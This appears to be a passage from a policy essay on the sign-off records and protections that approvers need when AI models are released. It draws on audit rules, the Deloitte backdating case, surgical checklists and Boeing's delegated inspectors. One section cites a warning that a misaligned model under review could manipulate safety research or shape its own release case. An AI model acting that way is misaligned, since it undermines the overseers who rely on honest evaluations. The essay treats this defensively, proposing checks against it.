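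| Edits to findings | Old and new wording, who changed it, at whose request and why | Version 5: the filter "fails in 14 of 50 long conversations". Version 6: it "can weaken in long conversations". Test lead made the change after a comment from the launch director; reason given: "clarity" |
| AI drafting | What an AI system wrote, and who checked it against what | An AI system drafted the summary and the filter section; test lead checked the filter section against the raw results; nobody checked the summary |
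| Reservations | Each condition and whether anyone has confirmed it | Limit conversations to 40 messages until the filter passes; product team confirmed on Wednesday at 09:30 |
| Signature | Name, role, time and meaning | P. Hargreaves, approver, Wednesday 08:50: agree with conditions |

Anyone who saw only the last row would count Hargreaves as a satisfied approver. The other rows show that she had the package for less than 17 hours, asked for two more days and didn't get them. She signed the next morning after adding a condition. This doesn't prove that she gave in, because a limit of 40 messages may have fully answered her worry. In that case, her signature is assent with a reservation. But a board member who read this entry would know to ask her about it, and would also want to know why "14 of 50" had disappeared.

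Her condition also changed the launch settings, so the hash beginning 51d0 doesn't match what the company launched. The company should have added the new hash and asked every approver to confirm it. Later changes need the same treatment. OpenAI says it will update its report on a covered model in the EU if further training materially changes the model's abilities and undermines the case for accepting its risks. A change that large should also cancel the old signatures.

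The deadline field should name who chose the launch date and who could have moved it. It may be the most unusual field in the record, because people tend to treat launch dates as fixed. With both names written down, a reader can later check whether one executive refuses every request for more time.

### Evidence that an AI system helped to write

The model under review may have helped write the case for releasing it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists model evaluations and safety research among the sensitive tasks developers give their own models. Charnock and colleagues warn that a misaligned or compromised model could manipulate safety research. The EU's code of practice already calls for developers to describe how they use a model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, though Charnock and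 colleagues note that it doesn't specify the details.

"A human reviewed this" is too vague for a sign-off record, because it could mean that someone corrected the grammar of an AI-written summary or that someone recalculated every figure from the raw test results. The record should name the AI system, the passages it drafted, the person who checked them and the material that person checked them against. If the system is the model awaiting approval, or a closely related model, someone should check its work on the safety findings from scratch.

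Approvers also use AI, and one who reads only a two-page AI summary of a 240-page package has seen much less of the evidence than a reader would assume from the "opened" time. They also don't see anything the summary leaves out. Approvers should be free to use these summaries, but the record should include the ones they read.

### Closing the file

Under the PCAOB's *AS 1215*, auditors must complete their work and reviews before allowing the client to use the audit report. They then have 14 days to assemble the final audit file. After that they may add documents but not delete any, and each addition must show the date, who prepared it and why it was added.

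Auditors used to have 45 days to assemble their final documentation, according to the Federal Register (2024). CPA Practice Advisor's *New PCAOB Rules Would Push Auditors to Assemble Final Documentation More Quickly* reports that the PCAOB wanted to leave less opportunity for improper changes, and that firms now finish electronic files faster than they once finished paper ones. An AI company could close its approval file before the launch. After the launch, everyone knows whether it went well, and the temptation to improve the file is strongest when it went badly.

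Three other audit rules are worth copying. The file must be clear enough for an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the client to understand. Auditors must keep information that contradicts their final conclusions on significant matters, along with a record of how they dealt with it. If the file doesn't mention a piece of work, the PCAOB does not accept an oral explanation alone as proof that the auditors did it. By that standard, an executive who says after an accident that "we discussed this at length" would need other evidence of the discussion.

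These rules depend on honest dates. In November 2016, the accounting firm Deloitte changed its Canadian audit software to date sign-offs by the computer's clock instead of letting staff choose the date. Some auditors responded by changing the clock. According to CPA Ontario's *Settlement Agreement* with the firm, at least 35 of the accounting body's members backdated about 930 sign-offs in 39 audits, more than half of them after the firm had issued its audit report. The US regulator told Compliance Week that some auditors deleted and replaced sign-offs so that the reviewer's date would come after the preparer's.

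Staff at Deloitte's national office had foreseen that auditors might change their computer clocks. They concluded that they could neither prevent nor detect it, and decided not to forbid it explicitly in case a warning gave people the idea. A partner reported the practice in February 2018. The next month, the firm removed auditors' ability to change their clocks, though at least one partner continued until May. Deloitte paid C$1.59 million in fines and costs (CPA Ontario, 2023). An AI company can avoid this problem by taking sign-off times from a server that nobody in the approval process controls.

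### How a hash chain exposes later edits

A server's administrators can still alter its records, and they work for the company. A hash chain makes such changes visible:

1. When someone adds an entry, the computer combines its text with the hash of the previous entry and calculates a new hash from the two together.
2. The next entry includes that new hash, so every entry depends on all the earlier ones.
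3. If somebody later edits an old entry, its recalculated hash no longer matches the one stored in the entry after it, and the chain breaks at that point.
4. A careful forger can recalculate every later hash as well, which makes the chain consistent again but changes the last hash.
5. Someone outside the company, such as a regulator, holds a copy of the original last hash. It doesn't match the forged one.

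In a toy version, each entry is a single number. Its hash is the remainder after multiplying the previous hash by 31, adding the entry and dividing by 97. The first entry uses 5 as the previous hash. The last column shows the hashes after a forger changes the number of failed conversations from 14 to 4 and recalculates the rest.

| Entry | Number | Original hash | Hash after the forgery |
|---|---|---|---|
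| Long conversations in which the filter failed | 14, changed to 4 | 72 | 62 |
| Reservations | 3 | 4 | 82 |
| Approvals | 1 | 28 | 21 |

The forged chain is internally consistent, but it ends in 21, and the regulator has 28 on file. The example's function has only 97 possible results, so the forger could adjust a few entries until the chain ended in 28 again. SHA-256, a widely used function, has about 10⁷⁷ possible results, which makes this infeasible.

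The outside copy is only a string of characters, so it reveals no trade secrets. The company should deposit the latest hash every evening during a review and again just before launch, because the outsider can detect changes only to entries made before the last deposit. Regular deposits also help expose false dates. If an auditor at Deloitte had set the clock back and signed after the firm issued its report, the sign-off would have come after the hash deposited on the day of the report, whatever date it carried.

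The chain can't prove that an entry was sincere or complete. If an approver writes "I agree" while thinking the opposite, the chain preserves the false statement. The chain breaks if someone deletes an entry, but it can't show that an objection was never written down. A company could also keep two chains and produce the more flattering one later, so the outsider should know before the review starts that there will be only one chain.

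### Records that were wrong from the start

Surgery offers a rare chance to compare a safety record with what people did. Before, during and after an operation, the team is supposed to go through a checklist aloud, covering items such as the patient's identity, allergies and the number of sponges used. *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (Møller, Sørensen and colleagues, 2025) compared video of 45 operations at a Copenhagen hospital with the patients' electronic records. On average, staff had ticked 89% of the items in the record, but the video showed that they had completed 47%.

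According to the records, team members introduced themselves in 43 of the 45 operations, but the video showed it in only three. The final check, just before the patient leaves, didn't take place in nine operations, but the records had it missing from only three, so at least six patients had a record of a check that never happened.

The video researchers counted an item only if someone said it aloud at the right time, so their results understate how much the staff checked. Staff did check the anaesthesia machine, for instance, but rarely said so. They counted the instruments and sponges aloud in every operation, but often too early for the count to qualify. Staff also left boxes blank for checks they had done. They confirmed the patient's identity in all 45 operations but ticked the box in only 39.

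Other hospitals have similar problems. *Compliance and Surgical Team Perceptions of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist* reviewed 13 studies of how closely teams followed the checklist. Teams started it in more than 90% of operations but varied widely in how much of it they finished. *Compliance with the surgical safety checklist in a hospital in Santander* describes anaesthetists who did their checks without ticking the boxes, and surgeons who filled in the form mechanically.

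A release file could go wrong in the same ways. A coordinator may tick "approver has reviewed the safeguards" on the assumption that the review happened, as the Danish nurses who filled in the record may sometimes have done. It is safer if approvers complete their own entries and the form requires something they can supply only after reading the evidence, such as the test result that worried them most.

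### Whether signing makes people more honest

A company might also hope the form itself will encourage honesty. In 2012, Lisa Shu and four colleagues reported that people cheated less when they signed a declaration of honesty at the top of a form instead of the bottom. In their first experiment, 37% of those who signed at the top overstated how many puzzles they had solved, compared with 79% of those who signed at the bottom. Governments tried the idea on their own forms.

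*Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) reports six studies that retested the original finding with 5,794 participants and found no effect. All five original authors co-wrote the paper. One of the studies repeated the first experiment with 1,235 people, about twelve times as many as the original.

A bigger problem was that somebody had moved rows of the original data by hand from one experimental group to another. Uri, Joe and Leif (2023) worked this out from the first experiment's spreadsheet in *Data Falsificada (Part 1)*, a post on the research blog Data Colada. Several rows were out of order, and the people in those rows showed an enormous effect. An Excel file contains a hidden list of the order in which the program calculates its formulas, and moving a row doesn't change its place in that list, so they could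 use the list to trace the moves. They had already shown in 2021 that the data for another of the article's experiments, at an insurance company, were fabricated. The journal retracted the article. According to Pesquisa FAPESP, Harvard later revoked the tenure of one of the article's authors after an investigation concluded that she had intentionally committed misconduct. She denies the misconduct.

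The hidden list was an accidental audit trail, and it was useful because whoever moved the rows apparently didn't know about it. A company can't count on such luck, so it has good reason to build the hash chain.

Signing may still be better than not signing, though Kristal and colleagues say they don't have enough evidence to judge. In *Collective Honesty?*, 2 of 20 people who signed at the top of a form overstated their results, compared with 9 of 23 who didn't sign. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.039), but the sample was only 43 people. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty*, which reports seven larger studies, suggests that written promises to be honest may help a little. A line such as "I have read the test results and could have refused" is therefore worth including anywhere on a release form, mainly because it would be awkward to sign if it were false.

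### Signs of pressure

A reader with a full set of records can look for patterns that pressure tends to leave, though each has innocent explanations.

**Late evidence.** Hargreaves had at most 140 minutes to read 240 pages before giving her first answer, which is at most 35 seconds a page. That pace would be alarming for a reviewer new to the material but normal for one who had read five earlier drafts, so the entry lists earlier versions. Packages that arrive a few hours before the deadline at every release are more worrying than a single late one, because after several releases the people who set the schedule know what will happen.

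**Bunched approvals.** A cluster of signatures on the last afternoon is weak evidence of pressure, because most people finish things just before they are due. The evidence is stronger if nine of twelve approvers sign within half an hour of a message from the chief executive, particularly if several had asked for more time that morning.

**Softened findings.** Managers who soften a finding are sometimes correcting a real mistake, as the director who edited the Bard assessment said she had done. The reader should check whether new evidence came with the change. It also helps to look at how many edits softened findings. If edits were equally likely to make a finding milder or more severe, the chance that at least nine out of ten would make it milder is 11/1,024, or about 1%. But first drafts may tend to be alarmist, in which case even fair editing would mostly soften them. It is therefore better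 to compare the edits managers asked for with those other specialists asked for.

**Vanishing reservations.** Suppose a company's approvers recorded reservations at 6 of the 20 gates where they had a week's notice, and at only 1 of the 20 where they had a day's notice. The difference looks damning. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, asks how often chance alone would produce a split this uneven. If notice made no difference and the seven gates with reservations fell at random among the forty, six or more would land in the week's-notice group with probability

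(38,760 × 20 + 77,520 × 1) / 18,643,560 ≈ 0.046

The first product counts the ways to get six in that group and one in the other, the second counts the ways to get all seven in that group, and the denominator counts the ways to choose seven gates out of forty. An equally uneven split in the other direction is just as likely, so the two-sided probability is about 0.09. Researchers conventionally call a result significant only if this probability is below 0.05. With twice as many gates and the same proportions (12 of 40 against 2 of 40), it would be about 0.006.

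No company has that many major releases. Gomez and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days. At that pace, forty gates would take twelve years, and by then the approvers, the rules and probably the company would have changed. Smaller updates and internal deployments would provide more cases, and companies could pool their figures.

Even a significant result wouldn't show that short notice kept reviewers from raising reservations. The company may give a day's notice mainly for trivial updates, which deserve fewer reservations. It could test whether short notice matters by giving reviewers an extra week on some randomly chosen minor updates.

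A reader who checks for many patterns will find some by chance. If each of the four tests above had a 5% chance of a false alarm and they were independent, a company with no pressure would still set off at least one about 19% of the time (1 − 0.95⁴). These signs are therefore weak grounds for accusing anyone, though they are good reasons to ask people questions.

### Asking the signers

The obvious people to ask are the approvers, a few weeks after launch, when the deadline has passed but they still remember the details. Someone from outside their management chain should hold the interviews, keep the answers confidential, and ask about particular events:

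- What would you have chosen if you had had another week?
- Did you leave anything out of your written answer?
- Who talked to you about your decision before you signed?
- What would have happened if you had refused?

The first question comes from the definition of pressured sign-off. If an approver answers "I'd have held it back", that is better evidence of pressure than any pattern in the timestamps.

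Interviews have their own weaknesses. Approvers may underestimate how far they gave way, as Asch's participants did. At Deloitte, investigators held about 100 interviews, in which auditors said they had backdated their sign-offs to show more accurately when they did the work. The firm accepted this explanation, but CPA Ontario's investigators later found that many of the dates didn't match the days the auditors had finished the work, and said the firm should have been more sceptical.

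The firm's computer records were no better by themselves. The logs of clock changes went back six months at most, and showed how long a clock was wrong but not what the auditor was doing. Investigators found most of the backdating by reading emails, which revealed only the cases people had written about. Investigators need both interviews and records, since each can expose errors in the other. Companies should also keep their system logs for as long as the approvals they support.

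### Auditing the gate

An internal auditor who reports to the board is well placed to do both. Gomez and colleagues list information such an auditor could use, including staff interviews, incident records, internal test results, policies and technical logs. They found little evidence that checks at AI companies yet cover governance or compliance with safety frameworks. They also cite earlier work warning that auditors may struggle to stay independent in fast-moving, founder-led companies.

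For each release, the auditor could rebuild the timeline from sources that the launch team doesn't control, such as the server that delivered the package and the approvers' calendars, and compare it with the sign-off record. This would provide an independent check on approvals, as the video did for the surgical checklist. The auditor could then interview the approvers about any differences.

Checking a sample of records may not be enough. If 3 of a company's 20 records were false and the auditor picked five at random, the chance of finding at least one false record would be only about 60%. With three or four major releases a year, the auditor can check the records for all of them and sample only the records for smaller updates.

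### How people adapt to the record

People will learn which fields the auditor checks. An approver can open a package as soon as it arrives and leave it open during dinner. A launch team can send an incomplete "version 1" two weeks early so that approvers seem to have had plenty of time, and a manager can ask for a milder finding before anyone writes the first draft. Rules against each trick will lead to new tricks, so the auditor should vary the checks and give more weight to what approvers wrote than to how long a file stayed open. Still, Deloitte was wrong to say nothing about the clock trick. A company that knows about a loophole it can't close should at least tell people that using it is misconduct.

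The times of arrival, first opening and signature are probably enough to collect. Only the auditor should see them for individual approvers, and the company should agree not to use them in performance reviews. Recording more, such as how long an approver spent on each page or what they typed and deleted, would catch some careless signers, but it would also give managers a detailed file on anyone who reads slowly or hesitates. Reviewers who knew that would be less likely to write down half-formed doubts. An AI company can't make its whole approval record optional, but it can ask for consent to anything beyond the basic fields. The Copenhagen hospital is a reasonable precedent, since it obtained written consent from both staff and patients before recording an operation and switched the system off if anyone declined.

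A more complete written record gives people more reason to talk off the record. An executive who knows that the file will show every comment on a finding can phone the test lead instead. Deloitte's investigation of its own backdating produced only oral reports. Some investigators work this way, but CPA Ontario thought the lack of a written report might have made the firm's reports to regulators less thorough.

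A company can ask each approver, on the sign-off form, whether anyone discussed the decision with them outside the record, and if so, who it was and what they wanted. Anyone named should get the chance to add their own account. Recording every conversation would be impossible, and trying to would make the company a miserable place to work. An approver might lie to protect a boss, but the boss can't be sure of that beforehand, so the question can still deter pressure.

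## Protecting the people who sign from interference and retaliation

Approvers are unlikely to name the executive who pressured them if that executive decides whether they keep their jobs. American aviation regulators have worked on this problem for years, because many of the people who approve Boeing's aircraft on the government's behalf are Boeing employees.

### Boeing employees who sign for the government

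The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't have enough staff to review every new aircraft fully, as Stars and Stripes (2021) reports, so it relies on manufacturers' employees for much of the work. Under organization designation authorization (ODA), a company forms a unit of its own engineers and inspectors, who check designs, inspect aircraft and issue certificates in the FAA's name. Boeing's unit has more than 1,000 members. Such units routinely handle over 90% of the certification work on large airliners, according to Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing's Delegated Workforce* (2022).

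While doing this work, a unit member is legally separate from Boeing and must act independently of it, but Boeing still pays the member's salary. Members who issue airworthiness certificates are approvers in the full sense. The certificate confirms that an aircraft is safe to operate, and issuing it is the last stage of production.

Federal regulations in the eCFR require the company to give unit members enough authority and to keep interference away from their work. In 2020, after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, Congress went further. The U.S. Code now makes it unlawful for a supervisor at a manufacturer of large airliners to interfere with a unit member, and lets the FAA fine the supervisor personally. Interference includes harassment, berating and threats that a reasonable person would think were meant to influence the member improperly. It also includes giving the member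 other duties that conflict with their work for the FAA, whatever the intent. An engineer who must both meet a production target and certify the same aircraft may therefore face interference even if no one harasses or threatens them.

The FAA's *Updated Policy on Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Holder Interference with ODA Unit* (2024) set out what should happen after a complaint:

1. The member reports the interference to the company or directly to the FAA.
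2. The company informs the FAA within two business days of learning about it, and has 30 days to investigate.
3. It sends the FAA its findings within another 15 days.
4. The FAA team that oversees the company has 30 days to review them, and a second FAA team has 30 more to check the first team's conclusion.
5. The FAA gives the company its answer within 15 days.

This adds up to 120 days before any extensions, which is too long to settle a dispute over an aircraft due for delivery that afternoon. The member's immediate defence is to refuse to sign. The policy treated a change to someone's pay, duties or workplace as reprisal if it was made because they had reported interference or considered reporting it. It also required companies to survey every member anonymously once a year about unreported interference. The policy ran until September 2025, and the FAA intended to move most of it into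 a permanent order.

### Pressure at the 787 factory

In August 2020, the FAA proposed fining Boeing about $1.25 million over events at its 787 factory in South Carolina (FAA, 2020). For 20 months, members of two units there had reported to managers who were not in approved positions. According to the FAA's letters, as described by the Anchorage Daily News (2020), managers berated inspectors, threatened to replace them, and waited outside aircraft to see how long inspections took.

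One dispute began on 26 February 2020, when an inspector found that a light didn't work at seat 50 of a 787. Managers wanted to deliver the aircraft to United Airlines by four that afternoon. A technician from the supplier replaced the light and stamped the job as finished, but he had worked without drawings or instructions, which the inspector needed to see. At least four senior managers came to make sure the aircraft went through on time, and one became agitated and said loudly that there were no instructions. The inspectors held out until someone resolved the problem later that day.

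The inspectors were right about the paperwork, since the FAA later found that the technician's entry was false. Still, it is easy to sympathise with a manager who thinks a cabin light is too minor a reason to delay an airliner.

In both cases behind the proposed fines, the FAA found that unit members had made sure the aircraft were safe before certifying them, despite the alleged pressure. These findings are encouraging, but they are weak evidence of how often pressure works. Inspectors who give in have a strong reason not to report it, because they would be admitting that they certified an aircraft they doubted. Reported cases therefore probably overrepresent inspectors who resisted.

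Boeing agreed in February 2021 to pay $1,217,854. The FAA had also alleged that managers refused to interview an employee for a promotion because the employee had reported undue pressure. Under the settlement agreement, the FAA dropped this allegation after looking further into the evidence, and took $33,333 off the penalty. Such retaliation is hard to prove because there are usually several plausible reasons for not promoting someone. Even if the FAA had proved the allegation, the additional $33,333 might have been less than the promotion was worth to the employee over a few years.

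### A 737 MAX and a delivery schedule

In September 2025, the FAA (2025) proposed fines of $3,139,319 for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. The violations included hundreds of quality failures at Boeing's 737 factory and a supplier's plant, and some were related to the panel that blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight in January 2024. The FAA also found that a Boeing employee outside the unit had pressured a unit member to sign off a 737 MAX so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule, even though the member had determined that the aircraft didn't comply with the applicable standards.

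The FAA didn't say in its announcement whether the member signed. If the member refused, the approval gate worked, as it had in South Carolina. If the member signed, this was a very clear case of pressured sign-off, because the signature contradicted the member's own earlier judgement. The FAA also didn't say how much of the $3.1 million was for the pressure or what happened to the two employees.

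*Boeing's $3.1 Million FAA Fine Payment Went Undisclosed* (Ryan, 2026) reports that Boeing paid the full amount in January 2026, but the public didn't learn of it for months. The FAA confirmed the payment to Reuters on 2 September (Air Data News, 2026). An undisclosed penalty can't reassure other inspectors who are deciding whether to refuse to sign.

### What the signers say

Surveys of unit members can reveal pressure that nobody reported. Boeing's figures have improved greatly, though not all the surveys are comparable.

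| Year | Who ran the survey | Members who perceived interference | Members worried about retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Boeing | About a third were concerned about it | No figure |
| 2019 | Boeing | 40% or 44%, depending on the report | 37% |
| 2021 | The FAA, with 32 members | About a third raised concerns about independence | No figure |
| 2022 | An outside firm that Boeing hired | 13.9% | 24.1% |
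| 2023 | An outside firm that Boeing hired | 12.1% | No figure |
| 2024 | An outside firm that Boeing hired | 8.9% | No figure |

The largest fall, between 2019 and 2022, may partly reflect a change in the survey, which Boeing handed to an outside firm that wrote new questions with the FAA's help. The later decline, from 13.9% in 2022 to 8.9% in 2024, is more convincing. About 700 members answered in 2022 and about 600 in 2024, and chance alone would rarely produce a drop that large in groups of that size. But a third of members didn't answer in 2024. If they had met interference twice as often as the members who answered, the figure for all members would have been about 12%. Boeing's *2025 Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report* (2025) describes a statistically significant improvement from 2022 to 2025 but doesn't give a percentage for 2025.

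Eugene Soltes, the Harvard professor who ran the 2022 survey, said that around 20% of employees at any large multinational typically fear retaliation for speaking up. By that standard, Boeing's 24.1% was fairly ordinary. Mike Dostert, a retired FAA safety engineer, called it "a terrible result", according to Gates in *Boeing reports safety oversight improved, though some engineers remain wary*. Dostert has the better argument, because a level of fear that may be tolerable across a whole company is more serious among people whose job includes refusing approval.

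In the FAA's small 2021 survey, one member described having to explain to a manager why they couldn't approve something, and indicated that the company then looked for another approver, according to CBS News' *FAA investigates safety culture at Boeing after complaints from engineers raise concern*. Thiokol did much the same when McDonald wouldn't sign for the Challenger launch. Protecting the person who refuses is of limited use if a manager can ask someone more willing to sign.

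In February 2024, an expert panel ordered by Congress published a detailed account of how retaliation could still happen at Boeing. The FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review* draws on more than 250 interviews and 4,000 pages of company documents. Boeing had moved members of its ODA unit under separate managers, and the panel thought this had reduced the opportunities for retaliation. But it found that opportunities remained, particularly in salary decisions and furlough rankings. Some engineers had barely met their new supervisors and still answered to the old ones. Members also described being reassigned, without asking to be, after they had raised concerns.

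The panel found that managers could end up investigating safety complaints from employees whose pay they set. Employees doubted that Boeing's reporting system, Speak Up, was anonymous, and preferred to tell their managers. Boeing says it no longer assigns a report to the filer's direct manager. Its ombudsperson for unit members reports to a board committee twice a year.

Some threats to a signer's independence came from outside Boeing. FAA staff told the panel that Boeing and FAA managers had sometimes made agreements that overruled both a unit member and the FAA's own oversight team without consulting either.

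### Whether fines deter pressure

The $3.1 million fine equaled about 25 minutes of Boeing's 2024 revenue, which was about $66.5 billion. The FAA said the fine was the most the law allowed.

A company that cared only about money would be deterred if the fine, multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, exceeded what it gained from the pressure. The penalty in the case of the light was $184,522. If the FAA caught one such incident in five (an invented figure), the expected cost would be about $37,000. A manager who thought delivering a 787 on time was worth more would have no financial reason to leave the inspector alone.

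Boeing's record also suggests that fines alone have little effect. The company paid $12 million under a 2015 settlement in which it promised to improve its compliance with FAA rules. The FAA (2021) later charged it another $5.4 million, partly because some managers hadn't given compliance enough priority. The pressure over the 737 MAX came after both payments.

Fining the supervisor could work better, since the person who applies the pressure would pay the fine. But the 2020 law covers only supervisors, and a colleague or a salesperson can apply just as much pressure. The FAA's 2025 announcement describes the person who pressured the unit member only as a Boeing employee and mentions no personal fine.

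Losing the right to self-approve is probably a stronger threat. The FAA stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019, after the crashes, and for the 787 in 2022, because of production problems. In 2022 it also renewed Boeing's wider authorization for three years instead of the usual five, and said it wanted to see improvements on interference. In a letter released by the Senate Commerce Committee (2025), Senator Maria Cantwell wrote that the US transport department's inspector general had since counted 34 allegations of undue pressure that Boeing reported to the FAA. The FAA renewed the authorization again in May 2025.

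From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates for some aircraft in alternating weeks. Over eight months, findings about production quality were comparable whether Boeing or the FAA issued the certificates, and the FAA returned the job to Boeing in full on 20 July 2026 (FAA, 2026). This is better evidence about Boeing's signers than a survey, because it compares their work with that of inspectors Boeing doesn't employ. However, the signers knew the FAA was watching, and their managers may have put less pressure on them because of it. An AI company could run a similar test by having outside assessors handle every other review of its minor model updates.

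Even protected inspectors depend on the work of people who lack that protection. Boeing surveyed about 2,100 manufacturing staff in May 2024, and only 47% agreed that schedule pressure did not cause their team to lower its standards, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *New Details of Boeing's Safety Failures and Pressure to Prioritize Profits* (2024). The engineers who run the tests at an AI company are in a similar position. If managers can pressure them freely, even a well-protected approver may approve a deployment based on unreliable evidence.

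### Reporting channels at Anthropic and OpenAI

No regulator appoints the people who approve AI models, so their protection depends mainly on company policy and employment law.

Anthropic's 2026 policy on noncompliance and retaliation is for staff who suspect that the company has broken its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. When Anthropic promised such a policy in October 2024, it said that staff could report anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, that the company would protect them from retaliation, and that complaints about the officer's own conduct would go to at least one board member.

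The last feature is essential because the officer is also one of the two people who approve Risk Reports. Without it, someone who thought the officer had signed too readily would have to complain to the officer. Complaints about the chief executive need a similar route to the board, particularly if the chief executive can replace the officer.

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy*, published in 2024, is broader and covers legal and ethical concerns across the company. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* directs employees to it if they think the company has breached the framework. Staff can use an anonymous hotline, and the policy recognises their right to go to government agencies. A general channel is easier to find and doesn't require employees to work out which rule somebody broke. Anthropic's narrower channel sends a complaint to someone who knows the safety rules well, but that person is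 more likely to have taken part in the decision.

Anonymity offers limited protection at either company because the details of a complaint can identify its author, as they can on a small review panel. Boeing employees' distrust of the Speak Up channel suggests that employees judge a channel by what happened to the last person who used it. OpenAI's dismissal of several safety researchers in 2026 may therefore matter more to its staff than the wording of its policy.

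### Protection for people who report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the main American law that specifically protects AI safety staff. It covers employees of frontier developers who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which would include most approvers. They may report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. The developer may not retaliate against them for reporting or use a contract to prevent it.

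To qualify for protection, an employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has violated the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 people being killed or seriously injured, or of over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An approver who complains only that the company allowed two days for a two-week review might not qualify.

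Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous internal channel. They must give the person who reported a monthly update and share reports with officers and directors every quarter, leaving out any officer or director whom the report accuses. This exclusion doesn't settle who investigates. In court, an employee who claims retaliation must show that reporting contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing anyway. This burden of proof would help in disputes like the one over the missed promotion interview at Boeing.

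SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about whether they followed their own safety frameworks. This could matter a great deal for sign-offs. Suppose a company's framework requires an approver's consent, the company launches without it, and a spokesperson then says the release followed the framework. An employee who reported this would be reporting a likely violation of the law. The company could argue that the statement was reasonable and made in good faith, a defense SB 53 allows. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so the doubts about Boeing's fines apply here too.

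New York's RAISE Act also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The governor signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. It has no whistleblower protection of its own, so employees in New York must rely on the state's general labour law.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, with support from both parties. It would protect employees and contractors who report AI-related violations of federal law, security vulnerabilities, or a failure to deal with a substantial danger to the public. It is still a bill and will lapse if it doesn't become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

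### Protection for people who refuse

An approver may refuse to sign because they think the model isn't ready, even if the company has obeyed every law and followed its own framework. Whistleblower laws offer little help to someone who loses a promotion for such a refusal, because the approver has no violation to report.

US aviation law covers this situation because it forbids the pressure itself, so the inspector in South Carolina didn't have to accuse Boeing of anything for the rules to apply. None of SB 53, the RAISE Act and the federal bill as introduced gives an approver at an AI company the same protection, though some general employment laws come closer.

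| Rule | Protects reporting? | Protects refusing to sign? |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation rules | Yes | Yes, because pressuring a unit member over an approval is itself a violation |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, for safety staff at frontier developers | No |
| California's general labour law | Yes, for violations of law | Only if taking part would break a law or regulation |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | No |
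| New York's general labour law | Yes | Yes, if the employee reasonably believes that the activity breaks the law or seriously endangers the public |
| Federal AI whistleblower bill | It would | No |

An approver who refuses to sign may be better protected in New York than in California. In California, an employee could safely refuse to sign a statement they knew to be false, but would have a weaker case for refusing to approve a lawful release they thought too risky. Even in New York, a court would have to decide whether a model posed a "substantial and specific danger", and nobody can be sure how it would apply those words to a chatbot.

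Federal law bars employers from punishing truck drivers for refusing to drive a vehicle if they reasonably fear that its condition will seriously injure someone and have asked the employer to fix it. A similar rule for AI could protect approvers who refuse in good faith over a reasonable concern, even if the concern turns out to be wrong. They would have to give their reasons in writing and say what evidence or safeguard would change their answer.

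A company could adopt this rule without waiting for legislation. It could also copy the broader part of the aviation definition and treat conflicting duties as interference, which would stop it from asking the head of a product to approve that product's safety.

### Making approvers harder to punish

Most of the retaliation that Boeing's unit members described happened, or could happen, through pay, rankings and assignments rather than dismissal. A ban on firing approvers would not prevent this, so the job must also be set up to give managers less control over approvers' pay, rankings and assignments.

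**Fixed terms.** OpenAI releases a major model about every 110 days, so an adviser on a one-year term sees three or four releases before coming up for reappointment. A single four-year term would cover about thirteen, and the approver would have no reason to be agreeable in order to win a second term. A guaranteed return to a job at the same level would also help, because otherwise the approver would spend the last year of the term seeking a job from the people whose models they are reviewing.

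**An approver's bonus shouldn't depend on release dates or on revenue from the model.** Adding a safety target to an ordinary bonus is a much weaker remedy. The expert panel calculated that product safety accounted for only about 4% of Boeing's annual executive bonus in 2022. Shares are harder to deal with, since many AI staff hold much of their wealth in them. A company could pay approvers more in cash, or make them wait several years to sell their shares, so that a successful launch week would matter less to them than a disaster two years later.

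Only the board should be able to remove an approver. The chief executive could request a removal, but the approver could answer the charges before the board decides. The board should also review any pay cut, reassignment or poor appraisal in the two years after an approver refuses a release. How well this protects approvers depends on how independent the board is.

Fixed terms and removal only by the board would be easy to provide for a handful of approvers but impractical for everyone who contributes to the evidence package. Those contributors could at least be covered by the ban on interference and have a way to report concerns outside their own management.

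### When protection goes wrong

A protected approver may be bad at the job. Their knowledge may be out of date, or they may apply a standard that no model could meet, or enjoy being important. Someone with a veto can also use it to bargain, for instance by holding up a release until the company gives their team more staff. Because protected approvers are hard to remove, the company may have to keep them for years. Delaying a release also does harm if the model would have been useful or would have fixed a dangerous fault in the previous one.

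Strict rules on interference can also discourage ordinary argument. At Boeing, the expert panel heard that engineers and unit members had become hesitant to discuss compliance with each other, and that some people saw heated technical discussion as interference. An AI company needs its engineers to speak up when an approver misreads a test. The rule should forbid threats, personal attacks and repeated demands that contain no new information, and explicitly allow anyone to challenge an approver's reasoning.

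Accusations of retaliation can also be wrong. The FAA withdrew its allegation against Boeing because of the evidence. A manager who passed over a difficult colleague for good reasons deserves a fair hearing too.

A company can deal with most of this by judging approvers on their conduct rather than their verdicts. The board should be able to remove an approver for failing to read the evidence, missing agreed deadlines, hiding a conflict of interest or trading approval for favours, but not for refusing a particular release. A pattern of refusals should still prompt questions. In the first section's example, a reviewer who is free to refuse would turn down about 20% of models, so three refusals in a row would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. The approver may have become unreasonable, or the company may have started building worse models. An outside expert could probably tell which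 by reading the reasons for the three refusals.

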